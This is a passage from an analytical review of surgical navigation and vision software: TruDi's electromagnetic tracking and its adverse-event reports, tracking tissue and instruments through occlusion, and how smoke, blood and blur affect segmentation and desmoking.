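TruDi locates instruments by electromagnetic tracking rather than with a camera, according to FDA's summary for version 3, which the agency cleared in July 2023. An emitter pad generates a magnetic field, which induces a current in a small sensor in the instrument's tip. The current depends on the sensor's position and orientation in the field, so the software can calculate the tip's position from it. A tracker on the patient's forehead allows the software to correct for head movement. The surgeon registers the scan to the patient by touching points on the face with a probe, and the software then draws the tip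 as an icon on the scan.

A bent shaft causes less error than it does with optical tracking because the sensor sits in the instrument's tip. But metal can distort the magnetic field, the forehead tracker can slip, and a poor registration shifts every position on the scan. Any of these could cause a silent failure, in which the display shows the instrument clearly but in the wrong place. The position also updates ten times a second, so an instrument moving at 20 mm a second travels 2 mm between updates.

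The accuracy specification is a root-mean-square error of 2 mm, so individual errors can be larger. If errors are normally distributed and equally likely in every direction, a system that only just met the specification would be off by more than 2 mm in about 39% of readings and by more than 4 mm in under 1%. Such errors matter near the carotid artery, which in places runs behind very thin bone beside the sphenoid sinus, deep behind the nose.

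In the manufacturer's bench tests, TruDi was more accurate than its specification required. Its average tracking error in a simulated operation barely changed, from 1.1 mm in version 2, which predates the machine learning, to 1.2 mm in version 3, which came after it. These figures don't show how either version performed in patients, and the FDA required no clinical data for version 3.

### What the learned software could have caused

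When Acclarent (2021) launched the software, it described two new features, TruSeg and TruPath. TruSeg segments the preoperative CT scan, labelling structures such as the eyes and brain, and TruDi alerts the surgeon when a tracked instrument comes close to one of them. TruPath calculates the shortest path that reaches a target without crossing bone. TruDi uses computer vision to interpret the scan and the magnetic system to locate the instrument.

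| What goes wrong | Possible sources | Could the learned software cause it directly? |
|---|---|---|
| The icon is in the wrong place on the scan | Distorted field, poor registration, slipped tracker, wrong instrument data | Not on the published design |
| No alert appears near the eye or brain | Wrong label on the scan, or wrong tip position | Yes, if the label is wrong |
| The suggested path crosses bone | Bone missed on the scan, or a fault in the path calculation | Yes |
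| The icon lags behind the instrument | Slow updates, overloaded computer | Only by taking up computing time |

Most of the reported injuries belong in the first row because they allegedly involved a wrong instrument position. Some coverage describes the tracking method differently from the FDA summaries. For example, in *AI-Powered Surgery Tool Repeatedly Injuring Patients, Lawsuits Claim*, Tangermann writes that TruDi uses the AI to confirm where the devices are inside the patient's head.

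The learned software could still be involved in two ways. First, if the software used learned labels to find the face on the scan during registration, a labelling error could shift every position. Neither Acclarent's announcement nor the version 3 summary describes such a link, but the summary doesn't mention machine learning, so its omission of a link is weak evidence that none exists. Second, the engineers who added the new features may have affected other parts of the program.

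An ordinary software change can misplace the icon. In September 2023 Acclarent told hospitals to stop using TruDi's curette, a scraping instrument, with software version 2.3.1, because the screen showed the tip in the wrong place. According to FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023), this could lead to a leak of brain fluid, damage to the skull base or impaired vision. The recall covered 141 units, and version 2.3.2 was the fix. FDA gave the cause as "Software Design Change", and its record contains no reference to machine learning. Reports of a fault like this would count toward the total for the years after AI was added, whether or not AI was involved.

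The strokes raise a different question, which is whether TruSeg labelled the carotid arteries at all. Acclarent's announcement and a Becker's Hospital Review account of a later TruDi blade both give the eyes and brain as examples of labelled structures, but neither mentions the carotids. If TruSeg did not label them, surgeons would have had no alert near these arteries even when the software worked as designed. A surgeon who had come to rely on alerts might have taken the absence of one as a sign of safety, which would be automation bias. Nothing public shows that this happened in either operation.

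The alleged 80% goal is also hard to interpret without knowing what the company was measuring. Tracking error is normally given in millimetres, so a percentage more likely refers to the labels or the path. Suppose it meant an IoU of 0.8 for an eyeball with a radius of 12 mm. A predicted outline that was uniformly too small would fall about 0.9 mm short of the true surface, and the alert would come slightly late. If 80% meant that the software found four out of five structures, it would give no alert for the fifth. The quoted words fit either reading, but the second would be far more worrying.

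Touching a known landmark can reveal a misplaced icon, but someone has to compare the labels with the scan to find a wrong label, preferably before the operation. Version 3 lets surgeons correct the segmentation by hand, but they have to notice the mistake first.

### From 8 reports to 100

An adverse event report is an unverified report to a regulator that a device malfunctioned or that a patient was harmed while it was in use. In the US, manufacturers must report the deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions they learn of. Hospitals have narrower duties, and anyone else may report voluntarily. None of them has to show that the device caused the harm. The FDA cautions that reports often lack detail, that several sometimes describe the same incident, and that reports alone can't establish blame.

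The periods before and after the change are similar in length, about 41 months and 50 months, if the second count runs to November 2025. Reports about TruDi rose from about 2.3 a year to at least 24, roughly a tenfold increase. Chance doesn't plausibly explain the increase, but as with the NavLock reports, the number of operations is missing, so nobody can calculate the risk per operation.

A small invented example shows why this matters. Suppose something goes wrong in 0.5% of operations, and that figure never changes.

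| Year | Operations | Problems | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 | 5 | 40% | 2 |
| Second | 10,000 | 50 | 40% | 20 |
| Third | 10,000 | 50 | 80% | 40 |

Suppose a device remains equally safe for three years. In the second year, it is used ten times as much, and the number of reports rises tenfold. In the third, staff report a larger share of the problems, and the number of reports doubles.

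TruDi's use probably did grow. The early period includes its launch, when few hospitals had the system, and the spring of 2020, when hospitals postponed much of their non-urgent surgery. The version 3 summary lists support for additional instruments, and Acclarent later introduced the blade that Becker's describes. New instruments bring their own malfunctions, and a powered blade carries different risks from a balloon. But none of this shows that use grew tenfold. If use only doubled and reporting habits stayed the same, reports per operation would have risen about fivefold, which would be a serious warning.

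Reporting habits may have changed too. A manufacturer can learn of an incident from a patient's lawyer and may then have to report it to FDA. The law firm Morgan & Morgan has a page inviting people with complications after sinus surgery to see whether they qualify for a TruDi claim. The Reuters story can't have inflated the count, which ended before the story was published, but Ralph's August 2023 court petition could have prompted some reports. Counts made after February 2026 will be even harder to interpret.

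Injuries are a better measure than malfunctions because staff are less likely to overlook them, but there are few to compare. If the number of operations per month had stayed the same, a split at least as uneven as 1 injury before and 10 after would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. If monthly use had doubled, the figure would be about 12%. Both calculations assume that the injuries were independent and equally likely to be reported to the FDA. Even modest growth in use would therefore leave the injury count inconclusive.

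The wider figures for AI devices have a similar weakness. Reuters found at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 about devices on the FDA's AI list. At least 115 of them, or 8%, mention problems with software, algorithms or programming. AI may have caused a different share of the problems, because a reporter may wrongly blame the software, and a surgeon who sees a misplaced icon usually can't tell which part of the system put it there.

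### The records that would settle it

To work out what caused a single injury, investigators would need the software version, whether TruSeg and TruPath were switched on, and the scan with its labels. They would also need the registration error, any landmark checks, and a log of tip positions and alerts. A low registration error wouldn't rule out a system fault, for the reasons Fitzpatrick gave, but a very high one would suggest a bad alignment.

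Investigators could then compare the log with a scan taken after the injury to tell these explanations apart. If the log showed the tip 8 mm from the artery when the instrument tore it, the tracking or registration was wrong. If the log correctly showed the tip at the artery wall and TruDi gave no alert, the investigators should check whether the software was supposed to label the artery and whether it did. If an alert did appear, they would need to check whether the surgeon saw it and had time to stop.

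Researchers could find out whether the new software raised the overall risk only if the company published the number of operations by month, software version and instrument. They could then compare injury rates between hospitals that used the old and new versions over the same months for similar operations. If 1 in 1,000 operations with the old software caused a serious injury and the new software doubled that rate, this comparison would need about 23,500 operations on each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

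## Tools and tissue hidden from the camera

Optical navigation stops when someone blocks the cameras' view of the markers, and the surgeon can see that it has stopped. Software that tracks tissue and instruments in the laparoscope's video has its view blocked far more often, because the surgeon's tools work directly in front of the lens. It may also keep marking an object's position on the screen after losing track of the object.

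*Surgical Tattoos in Infrared* (2023), which introduced a dataset for testing tissue-tracking software, suggests using tracking, among other uses, to keep a registration and a tumour's location up to date as the tissue moves. In principle, this could correct some alignment loss, but only if the tracker stays on the tissue.

### When the target disappears

Suppose a surgeon marks a spot on the liver, and a grasper then passes in front of it for one second. The simplest tracker leaves the marker at its last known position. This works if the liver stays still, but breathing moves it, and the camera may move too.

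Other trackers extrapolate from past motion. If the spot was moving right at 8 mm a second when the grasper covered it, the software places the marker 8 mm further right one second later. But if the patient started to breathe out halfway through that second, the spot may be back where it was when the grasper covered it.

A tracker can also attach to whatever now looks most like the target, such as the grasper's jaw or a nearby fold. The marker then moves smoothly with the wrong object. This is probably the hardest error for a surgeon to notice, because a correct marker moves the same way.

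Real programs combine these responses. *Point Tracking in Surgery* (Schmidt, Karaoglu and colleagues, 2026) describes seven programs entered in the 2025 STIR Challenge, a tissue-tracking contest. Team BlueJays' program tracked each point forward one frame and then back. If the point ended up too far from where it started, the program tried once more from the last frame in which the point was visible. If that also failed, it treated the point as hidden and left it where it was. Team NCT_TSO used a Kalman filter, which combines each new measurement with a forecast based on the point's position and velocity. Team CCG_DGIST ran two trackers side by side and froze any point for which their results differed greatly, until the software could recalibrate it from a stored frame.

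### How small errors add up

Frame-to-frame trackers use optical flow, which calculates how far each part of the picture has moved since the previous frame. How fast they drift depends on whether their errors are random or always in the same direction.

Ten seconds of video at 25 frames a second contains 250 frames. If each frame adds an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.1 pixel along one direction, the errors partly cancel. Their variances add up to 250 × 0.1² = 2.5, so the typical total error is √2.5, or about 1.6 pixels. A steady bias of 0.02 pixel a frame doesn't cancel, so it grows to 250 × 0.02 = 5 pixels.

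The bias is only a fifth as large as the random error in any single step, but the accumulated bias equals the accumulated random error after 25 frames. Over two minutes, the bias reaches 60 pixels, while the random error reaches about 5.5. If 20 pixels correspond to 1 mm of tissue, the bias puts the marker 3 mm off. Glare could cause a bias like this, since a reflection stays roughly in place while the tissue slides underneath it.

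The STIR results fit this pattern. Researchers tattoo the tissue with a dye that shows up in infrared light, which gives them true positions without giving the software extra landmarks. They photograph the dots in infrared at the start and end of each clip and record ordinary video in between. The 2025 test set has 32 clips with 234 tattooed points, filmed with a da Vinci 5 surgical robot on living pigs and on tissue outside the body. The score is the share of points whose final estimated position is within 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 pixels of the true one, averaged over the five distances.

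| Method | Within 4 pixels | Within 16 pixels | Within 64 pixels | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assume that nothing moved | 17.95% | 53.42% | 78.21% | 50.00% |
| Frame-to-frame tracking (RAFT) | 9.40% | 58.12% | 89.74% | 52.56% |
| Best contest entry (CCG_DGIST) | 47.01% | 94.87% | 99.57% | 82.99% |
| Multi-frame tracking (MFT) | 48.29% | 95.30% | 99.57% | 83.50% |

Frame-to-frame tracking was barely more accurate overall than assuming nothing had moved, and at the 4-pixel threshold it was less accurate. It followed large movements but lost fine accuracy, which is consistent with drift.

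MFT uses the same optical-flow model, so better matching between neighbouring frames doesn't explain its lead. It compares the current frame with the first frame of the clip and with those 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 frames back, then takes the most certain path along which the point was visible. When a point emerges from behind a tool, MFT can link it directly to a frame from before the tool covered it. MFT was one of the organisers' baselines, and no entrant beat it. Schmidt and colleagues suspect that teams tuned their programs too closely to the data from earlier rounds.

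These scores somewhat overstate the trackers' accuracy. The organisers measured only the final frame and used only points visible there, so an estimate could spend several seconds on a grasper and then recover without lowering the score. They also compared each estimate with the nearest tattoo, which could give credit for landing on the wrong one. The clips averaged 7.7 seconds, which left little time for drift. Even so, more than half of MFT's points ended at least 4 pixels off.

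### Wrong frames in the memory

SAM2 and its successor SAM3 are general-purpose models from Meta that outline an object throughout a video after a user marks it in one frame. SAM3 stores features from the marked frame and the six most recent frames, along with its masks for those frames (Bundele, Hosseinzadeh and Lensch, 2025, *ReMeDI*). It compares each new frame with this memory to draw a mask, then replaces the oldest of the six with the result.

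If a passing tool causes the model to extend its mask onto a neighbouring instrument, the model stores that mask as though it were correct. It then searches the next frame for something that resembles both instruments, and may well outline both again. If this continues for six frames, about a quarter of a second at 25 frames a second, every recent entry contains the mistake. Only the marked frame still has the correct mask, and the instrument may look quite different by then.

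A confidence threshold doesn't fully solve this. According to *SENTRY* (2026), SAM2 can still store high-confidence masks that don't fit the frames around them. The paper proposes testing each mask for short-term consistency before storing it. *UniSurgSAM* (2026) describes a more gradual problem in surgery, in which the outline drifts away from the target's edge when something obscures it. Its method adds a long-term memory that keeps a varied set of older frames.

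If the mask stored for the first frame is wrong, the tracker may have nothing to recover from. *SAM3RL* (2026), a paper on general video, traces a fault in SAM3's program that could occur under certain settings when one video followed another. The program sometimes read a mask before the computer had finished copying it, so it stored leftover data from the previous video as the first frame's mask. Because the tracker never restarted, it lost the object from the next frame onward.

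The memory can also cause a model to give a new instrument the label of an earlier one. In one surgical clip that Bundele and colleagues tested, a pair of bipolar forceps leaves the view at frame 75, and a different instrument enters about 50 frames later. SAM3 labels the new instrument as the bipolar forceps. The outline can still fit the instrument well, so a surgeon who checks only its edges won't find the error.

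A half-covered tool gets a low score, so a stricter filter that keeps out bad masks may also discard the last views of a tool before it disappeared, which the model needs to recognise it later. Bundele and colleagues divided the memory in two. One half accepts only masks with a reliability score of at least 0.95. When a tool reappears, the software fills the other half with frames from before the occlusion, accepting scores as low as 0.75. Over three frames, it then compares the tool's appearance with stored examples of every instrument, and changes the label if another instrument fits better.

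This raised the mean IoU across instrument types from 68.4% to 74.3% on one public set of surgical clips and from 66.5% to 74.4% on another. Each clip had only 225 frames in the first set and 149 in the second, so an hour-long operation could still reveal errors that didn't appear in the clips.

*Detector-in-the-Loop Tracking* (Wang, Alattar and colleagues, 2026) tested SAM2 on emergency intubation, in which a clinician watches a video while guiding a breathing tube between the vocal cords. The test used 24 recordings from air ambulance transports, about five minutes of video in total, and counted the opening between the cords as missed when the predicted box had an IoU below 0.5. SAM2 missed it 22.24% of the time, while an ordinary detector with no memory of earlier frames missed it 8.81% of the time. The detector had the advantage of training on labelled images of the larynx, and SAM2's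 memory didn't make up for that.

The researchers then combined the detector with SAM2. When the detector is confident and its box disagrees with SAM2's, the software erases SAM2's memory and restarts it from the detector's box. This reduced the misses to 6.85%. Wang and colleagues credit the memory correction, but their comparison suggests that it contributed little, because averaging the two boxes without correcting the memory gave 7.01%. When the detector was trained on only 30% of the images, the combination did worse than the detector alone, missing 23.55% compared with 21.08%. This may be because a poor detector sometimes replaces a correct memory with a wrong one.

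### Why 82% accuracy can mean little

Software can keep tracking through an occlusion or warn the surgeon about it. The system in *Augmenting Real-time Visualization in Minimally Invasive Surgery with Particle Filtering* (Sarkar, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) does some of both. A detector finds the instruments and the region where the surgeon is working. For each, a particle filter keeps 100 estimates of its position. The filter shifts the estimates according to recent motion, adds random noise, and gives more weight to those closest to the next detection. If the detector fails for a few frames, the estimates keep moving and the marker stays on the screen.

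The system raises an alarm when the estimated positions of an instrument and the working region come within a set distance of each other in the image. Distance is a rough substitute for overlap, because a long shaft can cross the region while its midpoint is far away, and a tool can sit beside the region without covering any of it. The software also estimates depth, but the alarm rule doesn't use it.

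On 770 labelled frames, the system was right 81.95% of the time, or on 631 frames. Instruments truly hid the region in only 28 frames. A program that never raised an alarm would have been right on the other 742, so its accuracy would have been higher. The accuracy figure also doesn't reveal how many of the 28 occlusions the system caught:

| | System, if it caught all 28 | System, if it missed all 28 | Program that never raises an alarm |
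|---|---|---|---|
| Occluded frames missed | 0 | 28 | 28 |
| False alarms | 139 | 111 | 0 |
| Frames judged correctly | 631 | 631 | 742 |
| Accuracy | 81.95% | 81.95% | 96.36% |

The miss rate could therefore lie anywhere from 0 to 100%, while the false-alarm rate is between 15% and 19%. Sarkar and colleagues set the threshold to accept false alarms in exchange for fewer misses, so the true result is probably closer to the first column. But even in the best case, only 28 of 167 alarms were real, and a surgeon who gets about five false warnings for each real one may soon ignore them all.

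Twenty-eight frames are also too few to establish a low miss rate. Even if the system caught all of them and they were independent, the true miss rate could still be 10%. Frames from the same occlusion look alike, so the real uncertainty is larger.

The system draws a green box around an instrument when it classifies the area as safe. To do this it must locate the working region, but its detector found only 32% of the labelled regions in validation images. A green box could therefore mean that the view is clear or that the software has misplaced the region. Thirteen clinicians who answered a survey mostly liked the coloured boxes, but nobody has yet measured whether the boxes improve a surgeon's performance.

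### When the overlay blocks the view

Guidance software can hide an instrument from the surgeon even when the camera has a clear view of it. For example, a panel showing a scan might cover the tip of a scalpel. Yang, Xiu and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Visual Obstruction Detection in Surgical Augmented Reality*, built a program to detect this.

The program compares the plain picture with the augmented one to find which pixels the virtual content covers. A small vision-language model, which takes an image and produces text, names the important objects in the plain picture. SAM3 then outlines those objects, and the program checks whether the virtual content overlaps any outline. If the number of objects named doesn't match the number of outlines, a larger model repeats the naming.

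The researchers pasted virtual content onto 350 still photographs, each showing a single surgical tool. The program judged 87.43% of them correctly and made 44 errors. The failures they examined came from misnamed tools or missing masks. In one example, the model named a scalpel as a thermometer, so SAM3 searched for the wrong object and the program reported an obstruction that wasn't there. In another, the model correctly named a syringe but SAM3 produced no mask for it, so the program had no outline to check for overlap and treated the covered syringe as unobstructed.

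Improving the first step alone may not help. The larger model by itself named the tool correctly in 92.57% of images, but the final judgement was then right in only 79.71%. Yang and colleagues think the model's wording was sometimes too specific or ambiguous for SAM3 to use.

The program was also slow, taking 479 milliseconds on average, or about 12 frames at 25 frames a second. In that time an instrument moving at 50 mm a second travels 24 mm, so a warning could arrive after the tool has left the covered area or gone deeper into it. The photographs also contained no moving hands, bleeding tissue or second instrument, and no clinician validated the labels. The test shows that the method can work on simple images, but not that it would work in an operating room.

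### Filling in the hidden region

Software can also try to make the instrument look transparent. This would be most clearly useful in eye surgery, where the working area spans a few millimetres and the incision limits how far the surgeon can move a tool aside. Pulling the tool out to look disturbs the eye, so surgeons often continue and estimate what lies underneath from what they saw a moment earlier.

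*TransGHOST* (Nataraj, Sogabe and colleagues, 2026) automates that estimate by copying recent pixels. The software outlines the instrument and searches the previous 12 frames, about 0.4 seconds of video, for the newest one in which the hidden region was visible. It aligns that frame with the current one using only tissue visible in both, then copies the missing patch and records the source of each copied pixel. Where no earlier frame supports a pixel, it leaves the instrument on the screen and marks the gap.

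They tested it on recordings of cataract surgery in dogs. They pasted cut-out images of instruments onto frames in which the tissue was visible, so that they could compare the filled region with the original. They scored the match by peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels (dB), where a higher figure means a closer match.

TransGHOST scored 35.34 dB on 178 samples when given the instrument's true outline. LaMa, a model that fills the hidden area with plausible content generated from the rest of the current frame, scored 31.89 dB with the same outlines. When TransGHOST had to find the outline itself, its score fell to 31.89 dB, the same as LaMa's, so much of its advantage depends on locating the instrument's edge accurately.

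The copied patch quickly becomes less accurate as the reference frame ages. In a separate test, the score fell from 33.42 dB with a reference one frame old to 28.06 dB with one 0.4 seconds old. On a brightness scale of 0 to 255, the typical error rose from about 5 levels to about 10. Two old methods that fill the gap by spreading the surrounding colours into it scored around 28.5 dB, so copying from a frame 0.4 seconds old was no more accurate than using these methods.

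The average score may also understate the danger of an out-of-date image, because a pasted instrument doesn't press, cut or tear the tissue beneath it as a real one does. If a real tool tears a membrane, TransGHOST could show intact membrane over the tear until its stored frames run out. Older frames are most likely to be wrong under the tool's tip, where the surgeon most needs current information.

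A generated image may show anatomy that no camera recorded. It could continue a vessel in a straight line where the real one branches, or cover a bleeding point with healthy-looking tissue. Nataraj and colleagues point out that a generative method could match TransGHOST's score and still provide no evidence of what was there. Copied pixels have a known source and age, but the surgeon benefits from this information only if the display shows it, because a seamless patch looks like live video.

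TransGHOST could plausibly help surgeons, but nobody has measured the benefit yet. Nobody has tested TransGHOST during live surgery or on a robot that acts on its output, although its median delay of 52 milliseconds is short enough to try.

### Limiting the harm from a lost target

The simplest safeguard is to remove a marker from the screen once its position is no longer reliable. How long it stays after the last reliable sighting should depend on how fast the tissue moves and how much error the surgeon can tolerate. If tissue can move at 10 mm a second and an error of 2 mm is acceptable, the marker should disappear after 0.2 seconds, or five frames at 25 frames a second. If the tissue moves at no more than 1 mm a second, the marker could stay for two seconds. Removing the marker lets the surgeon see that tracking has failed, but a marker that keeps flickering on and off will irritate surgeons.

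As a compromise, the display could show the marker's age by fading the marker, labeling it "last seen 1 s ago", or surrounding it with a circle that widens at the tissue's maximum speed. The same cues would suit a patch copied from an earlier frame.

All of these depend on the software detecting that it has lost the target. If the tracker has started following the grasper instead, it still registers a good match and the clock never starts. BlueJays' forward-and-back test may not help either, because the tracker can follow the grasper consistently in both directions. A check needs information from outside the recent frames, such as the frame in which the surgeon first marked the target, or a detector trained to recognise it. If neither confirms the target, the software's safest course is to ask the surgeon to mark it again.

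A second viewpoint can show tissue that a tool hides from the first. Nataraj and colleagues cite a 2016 system by Koreeda and colleagues that made instruments look transparent by using images from a second endoscope, taking 62.4 milliseconds per frame. The second endoscope provides a live view with no invented detail, but it usually needs its own incision and a person or device to hold it.

Many surgical robots already have a stereo endoscope with two lenses side by side. The lenses are so close together that a nearby tool will often block both, but comparing their pictures can still reveal tracking errors. NCT_TSO's program tracked each point separately in the left and right pictures, calculated its 3D position, and rejected results that strayed too far from the predicted motion. It won the 3D part of the STIR Challenge with an average score of 68.46%, compared with 58.68% for a baseline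 that assumed nothing had moved, but only a third of its points finished within 2 mm of their true positions.

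## Smoke, blood and blur in surgical video

Smoke, blood on the lens and blur can spoil the whole picture at once, including the surroundings that a tracker could have used to find a lost target. A grasper in front of the liver, by contrast, hides one part of the picture and leaves the rest sharp.

### What each disturbance does to the image

Cautery boils the water in tissue and breaks down its proteins and fats, which produces smoke. The smoke blocks part of the light coming from the tissue and scatters some of the endoscope's own light back into the camera. Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Smoke*, describe this with an equation that researchers also use for outdoor haze:

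I = J × t + A × (1 − t)

Here, I is the recorded brightness of a pixel, J is its brightness without smoke, A is the brightness of the scattered light, and t is the share of the tissue's light that gets through the smoke.

Suppose a steel instrument has a brightness of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the tissue beside it 0.3. Smoke with a brightness of 0.9 lets 40% of the light through. The camera then records 0.78 for the instrument and 0.66 for the tissue, so the difference shrinks from 0.30 to 0.12. Colour fades too, because the equation applies separately to red, green and blue. Tissue with a red value of 0.6 and a green value of 0.2 is recorded as 0.78 and 0.62, a pale pink. A model that finds instruments by their edges and by the contrast between grey steel and red tissue loses much of both cues.

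Fog forms on the lens because of temperature differences and has a similar effect to smoke, but it is broader and more uniform, according to *Benchmarking Endoscopic Surgical Image Restoration and Beyond* (2025).

Blood mainly affects colour and texture. It fills the weave of gauze and turns the gauze the same red as the surrounding tissue. A drop on the lens is too close to be in focus, so it appears as a red smear over part of the view.

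Movement or poor focus causes blur, which averages each pixel with its neighbours. If the blur averages over five pixels across a bright line one pixel wide, the line keeps only a fifth of its contrast. A wide instrument shaft stays visible with a soft edge, so thin vessels and instrument tips are the first to become hard to see.

Dim light shrinks every difference in brightness. Ding, Zhang and colleagues point out in *SegSTRONG-C* (2024) that it can also add noise, because the camera raises its sensitivity to compensate. They found that reduced visibility and domain shift both contribute substantially to the resulting errors. Training can teach a model to use faint edges, but not to recover edges the camera never recorded.

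### The loss in accuracy

Most of these studies score masks with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the overlap between the predicted and reference masks divided by the sum of their areas. Dice is usually higher than IoU for the same mask; for example, an IoU of 0.5 corresponds to a Dice score of 0.67.

Ding and colleagues built a benchmark by recording the movements of a da Vinci robot over animal tissue and replaying them under different conditions. They used a fog machine for smoke, fake blood for bleeding and a dimmed camera light for darkness. Because the instruments moved identically each time, any change in the score should come mainly from the disturbance. Models trained on clean video scored above 0.9 on clean test video and lost accuracy under every disturbance. General-purpose models of the SAM family, including SAM2 and SAM3, also did worse in smoke and blood, and failed badly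 in dim light.

In *Test-time adaptation for surgical instrument segmentation under visual degradations*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) digitally added disturbances to 901 frames of robotic surgery. Their model, a small network suited to fast processing, scored 0.917 on the clean frames.

| Disturbance | Mild | Medium | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood | 0.913 | 0.901 | 0.876 |
| Blur | 0.915 | 0.905 | 0.877 |
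| Low light | 0.910 | 0.863 | 0.369 |
| Smoke | 0.910 | 0.903 | 0.898 |

Smoke had almost no effect in this table, but the severity levels are not comparable between rows. Severe smoke consisted of 10 to 16 blurred grey ellipses, each only 22% to 41% opaque, although they could overlap. Severe low light cut brightness to between 24% and 38% of the original, reduced contrast and added noise. The table is therefore good evidence that this model fails in low light, but much weaker evidence that it can cope with thick smoke.

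Physical smoke had a larger effect in a study by Lu and colleagues, who used a fog machine to fill a sealed chamber containing pig organs. SAM3 outlined the instruments in clear and smoky images of the same scenes, and the two sets of outlines had an average IoU of 81.15%. Because the clear-image outlines could also contain mistakes, this figure measures how much the smoke changed SAM3's outlines rather than their accuracy.

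A fog machine doesn't reproduce the conditions of an operation. Cautery smoke differs from digitally added smoke in density, distribution, fine structure and turbulence, according to *AI-based smoke removal in robotic urooncologic surgery* (Buck, Janßen and colleagues, 2026). It also appears where a heated instrument touches tissue. Ding and colleagues avoided real cautery smoke because they could not have separated its effect from that of the instrument's position. This made the experiment cleaner, but the results may not apply when real smoke is thickest around the instrument's tip.

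Results on real video are more mixed. *First Investigation of Deep Learning for Intraoperative Gauze Segmentation* (Tomar, Broß and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could outline surgical gauze, which staff sometimes leave inside a patient by mistake. The video came from 16 robotic operations at one German hospital. Surgeons chose one test set with varying amounts of blood (1,315 frames from four patients) and another with heavy bleeding (443 frames from four others).

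Earlier work found that blood makes gauze harder to detect, but in Tomar and colleagues' study, eight of the ten model configurations had a higher Dice score on the bloody set than on the general set. The best, a pretrained SegFormer, scored 0.85 on the bloody set and 0.82 on the general set. Tomar and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which contained plenty of blood-soaked gauze. That is plausible, but the two sets show different patients and scenes, so the bloody frames may have been easier for another reason, such as larger gauze.

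SegFormer's outlines also matched the true edge of the gauze less closely on the bloody set. A large piece of gauze can have a high overlap score even if its border is wrong, because most of its pixels lie in the middle. An inaccurate border may not matter if the software only warns staff that gauze is present, but it matters more if a robot has to avoid or grip the gauze.

There is less evidence on how smoke, blood and blur affect the recognition of anatomy than the recognition of instruments. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, a review of software for gallbladder surgery, found few studies that reported separate results for active bleeding, smoke or a dirty lens. Many studies excluded difficult cases or included too few of them.

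### Training on degraded images

The easiest remedy is to degrade the training images on purpose while keeping their correct labels. Developers paste on red ellipses to imitate blood, blend in cloud-like patterns to imitate smoke, and lower the brightness. The model then has to rely on cues that remain after these changes.

Models can handle blood, smoke and low light very well without having trained on them. Ding and colleagues ran their benchmark as a contest in which teams could train only on clean recordings, and the winning results averaged 0.94 across the three conditions. In further experiments, making general changes to the training images improved robustness, and imitating specific disturbances improved it further. Making the network larger did not help on its own.

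The contest results are weaker evidence of how models handle disturbances that nobody anticipated, because the organisers had named smoke, bleeding and low brightness as examples of what a model should withstand. At least seven of the ten teams added artificial smoke or fog to their training images. One team trained a separate model for each of the three disturbances, which would be useful in an operation only if something identified the disturbance first. Ding and colleagues found that imitating specific disturbances improved overall robustness, so some of the benefit seems to carry over to other disturbances. But they caution that imitation works best when developers know the disturbance in advance and can simulate it realistically.

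The balance of the training data also matters. Tomar and colleagues expanded their training set from 3,931 frames to 19,801 by using software to carry hand-drawn masks forward through the video. Nearly all the models improved on the general test set, but most got worse on the bloody one, a decline that a developer checking only the general score would have missed. The decline probably occurred because the added frames contained a larger share of clean or lightly stained gauze.

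### Restoring the picture

Desmoking software tries to reverse the equation above and recover J, the picture without smoke. It has to estimate both the smoke's brightness and how much light gets through it.

An older method assumes that in a clear picture, nearly every small patch contains a pixel that is very dark in red, green or blue. Smoke brightens all three colours, so the method estimates how thick the smoke is from the darkest value in each patch. Sheng, Fan and colleagues explain in *SurgiATM* (2025) that the method was designed for outdoor haze and has trouble inside the body. A grey or white instrument isn't dark in any of the three colours, so the software can mistake it for smoke. The method also assumes even lighting, but the endoscope's light fades towards the edge of the view.

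Neural networks learn the correction from pairs of smoky and clear pictures. Lu and colleagues, who work for the da Vinci's manufacturer, trained one on about 80,000 pairs with artificial smoke. They also collected 5,817 real pairs with the fog machine and tested the network on 2,720 of them. Its output had a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 20.61 dB, which corresponds to a typical error of about 24 brightness levels out of 255. This was the best result among the nine methods they compared. Further training on the other 3,097 real pairs raised the ratio to 23.57 dB, reducing the typical error to about 17 levels.

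The clearer pictures barely helped other software. SAM3's IoU rose from 81.15% on the smoky pictures to 81.48% after desmoking, and to 81.81% with the further-trained version. Six of the eight competing methods made SAM3's outlines worse. Depth software, which compares the views from the endoscope's two lenses, was most accurate without desmoking. Its average error was 47.22 mm on the smoky pictures, 49.42 mm after desmoking with the new network, and higher still with some of the competing methods. Lu and colleagues suggest that desmoking may disturb the match between the left and right pictures, which the depth software needs.

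Desmoking can make a picture clearer without making it more accurate. Recovering J means dividing by t, so if only a tenth of the light gets through, an error of 2 brightness levels in the recording becomes an error of 20 in the restored picture. If no light gets through, anything the network fills in is a guess, just like a model's reconstruction of the area behind an instrument. Desmoking could also erase a thin, pale strand of tissue that resembles a wisp of smoke.

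The risk depends partly on how developers train the network. Some train it on unpaired images, using a second network to judge whether the output looks like a clear surgical image. This rewards plausible anatomy whether or not it is correct. Mahalingam, Murugan and colleagues (2026) warn in *A lightweight hybrid CNN-transformer model for smoke removal in laparoscopic surgery images* that such methods sometimes produce "anatomical hallucinations".

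Sheng and colleagues reduce the opportunity for this by limiting how much the network can change each pixel according to the estimated thickness of the smoke, so clear areas stay almost as the camera recorded them. The safeguard is weakest in dense smoke, where the network can change pixels the most and has the least visible detail to work from. It slightly improved instrument outlines on real smoky video for all ten desmoking methods it was added to. However, the scores only compare each method with and without the safeguard, so they don't establish that desmoking is better than leaving the video unprocessed.

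Clinicians have not been very impressed with smoke removal either. Buck and colleagues showed 20 urology clinicians ten short clips of real cautery smoke beside versions processed by a network trained on artificial smoke. Half disagreed that the processed video looked clearer, and 35% noticed distracting artefacts such as grey borders. For anatomical detail, 75% judged the two versions equal and 25% found the processed one slightly better. Although the network processes five frames together to reduce flicker, 20% thought its video was less stable than the original. Still, 40% rated the system useful overall.

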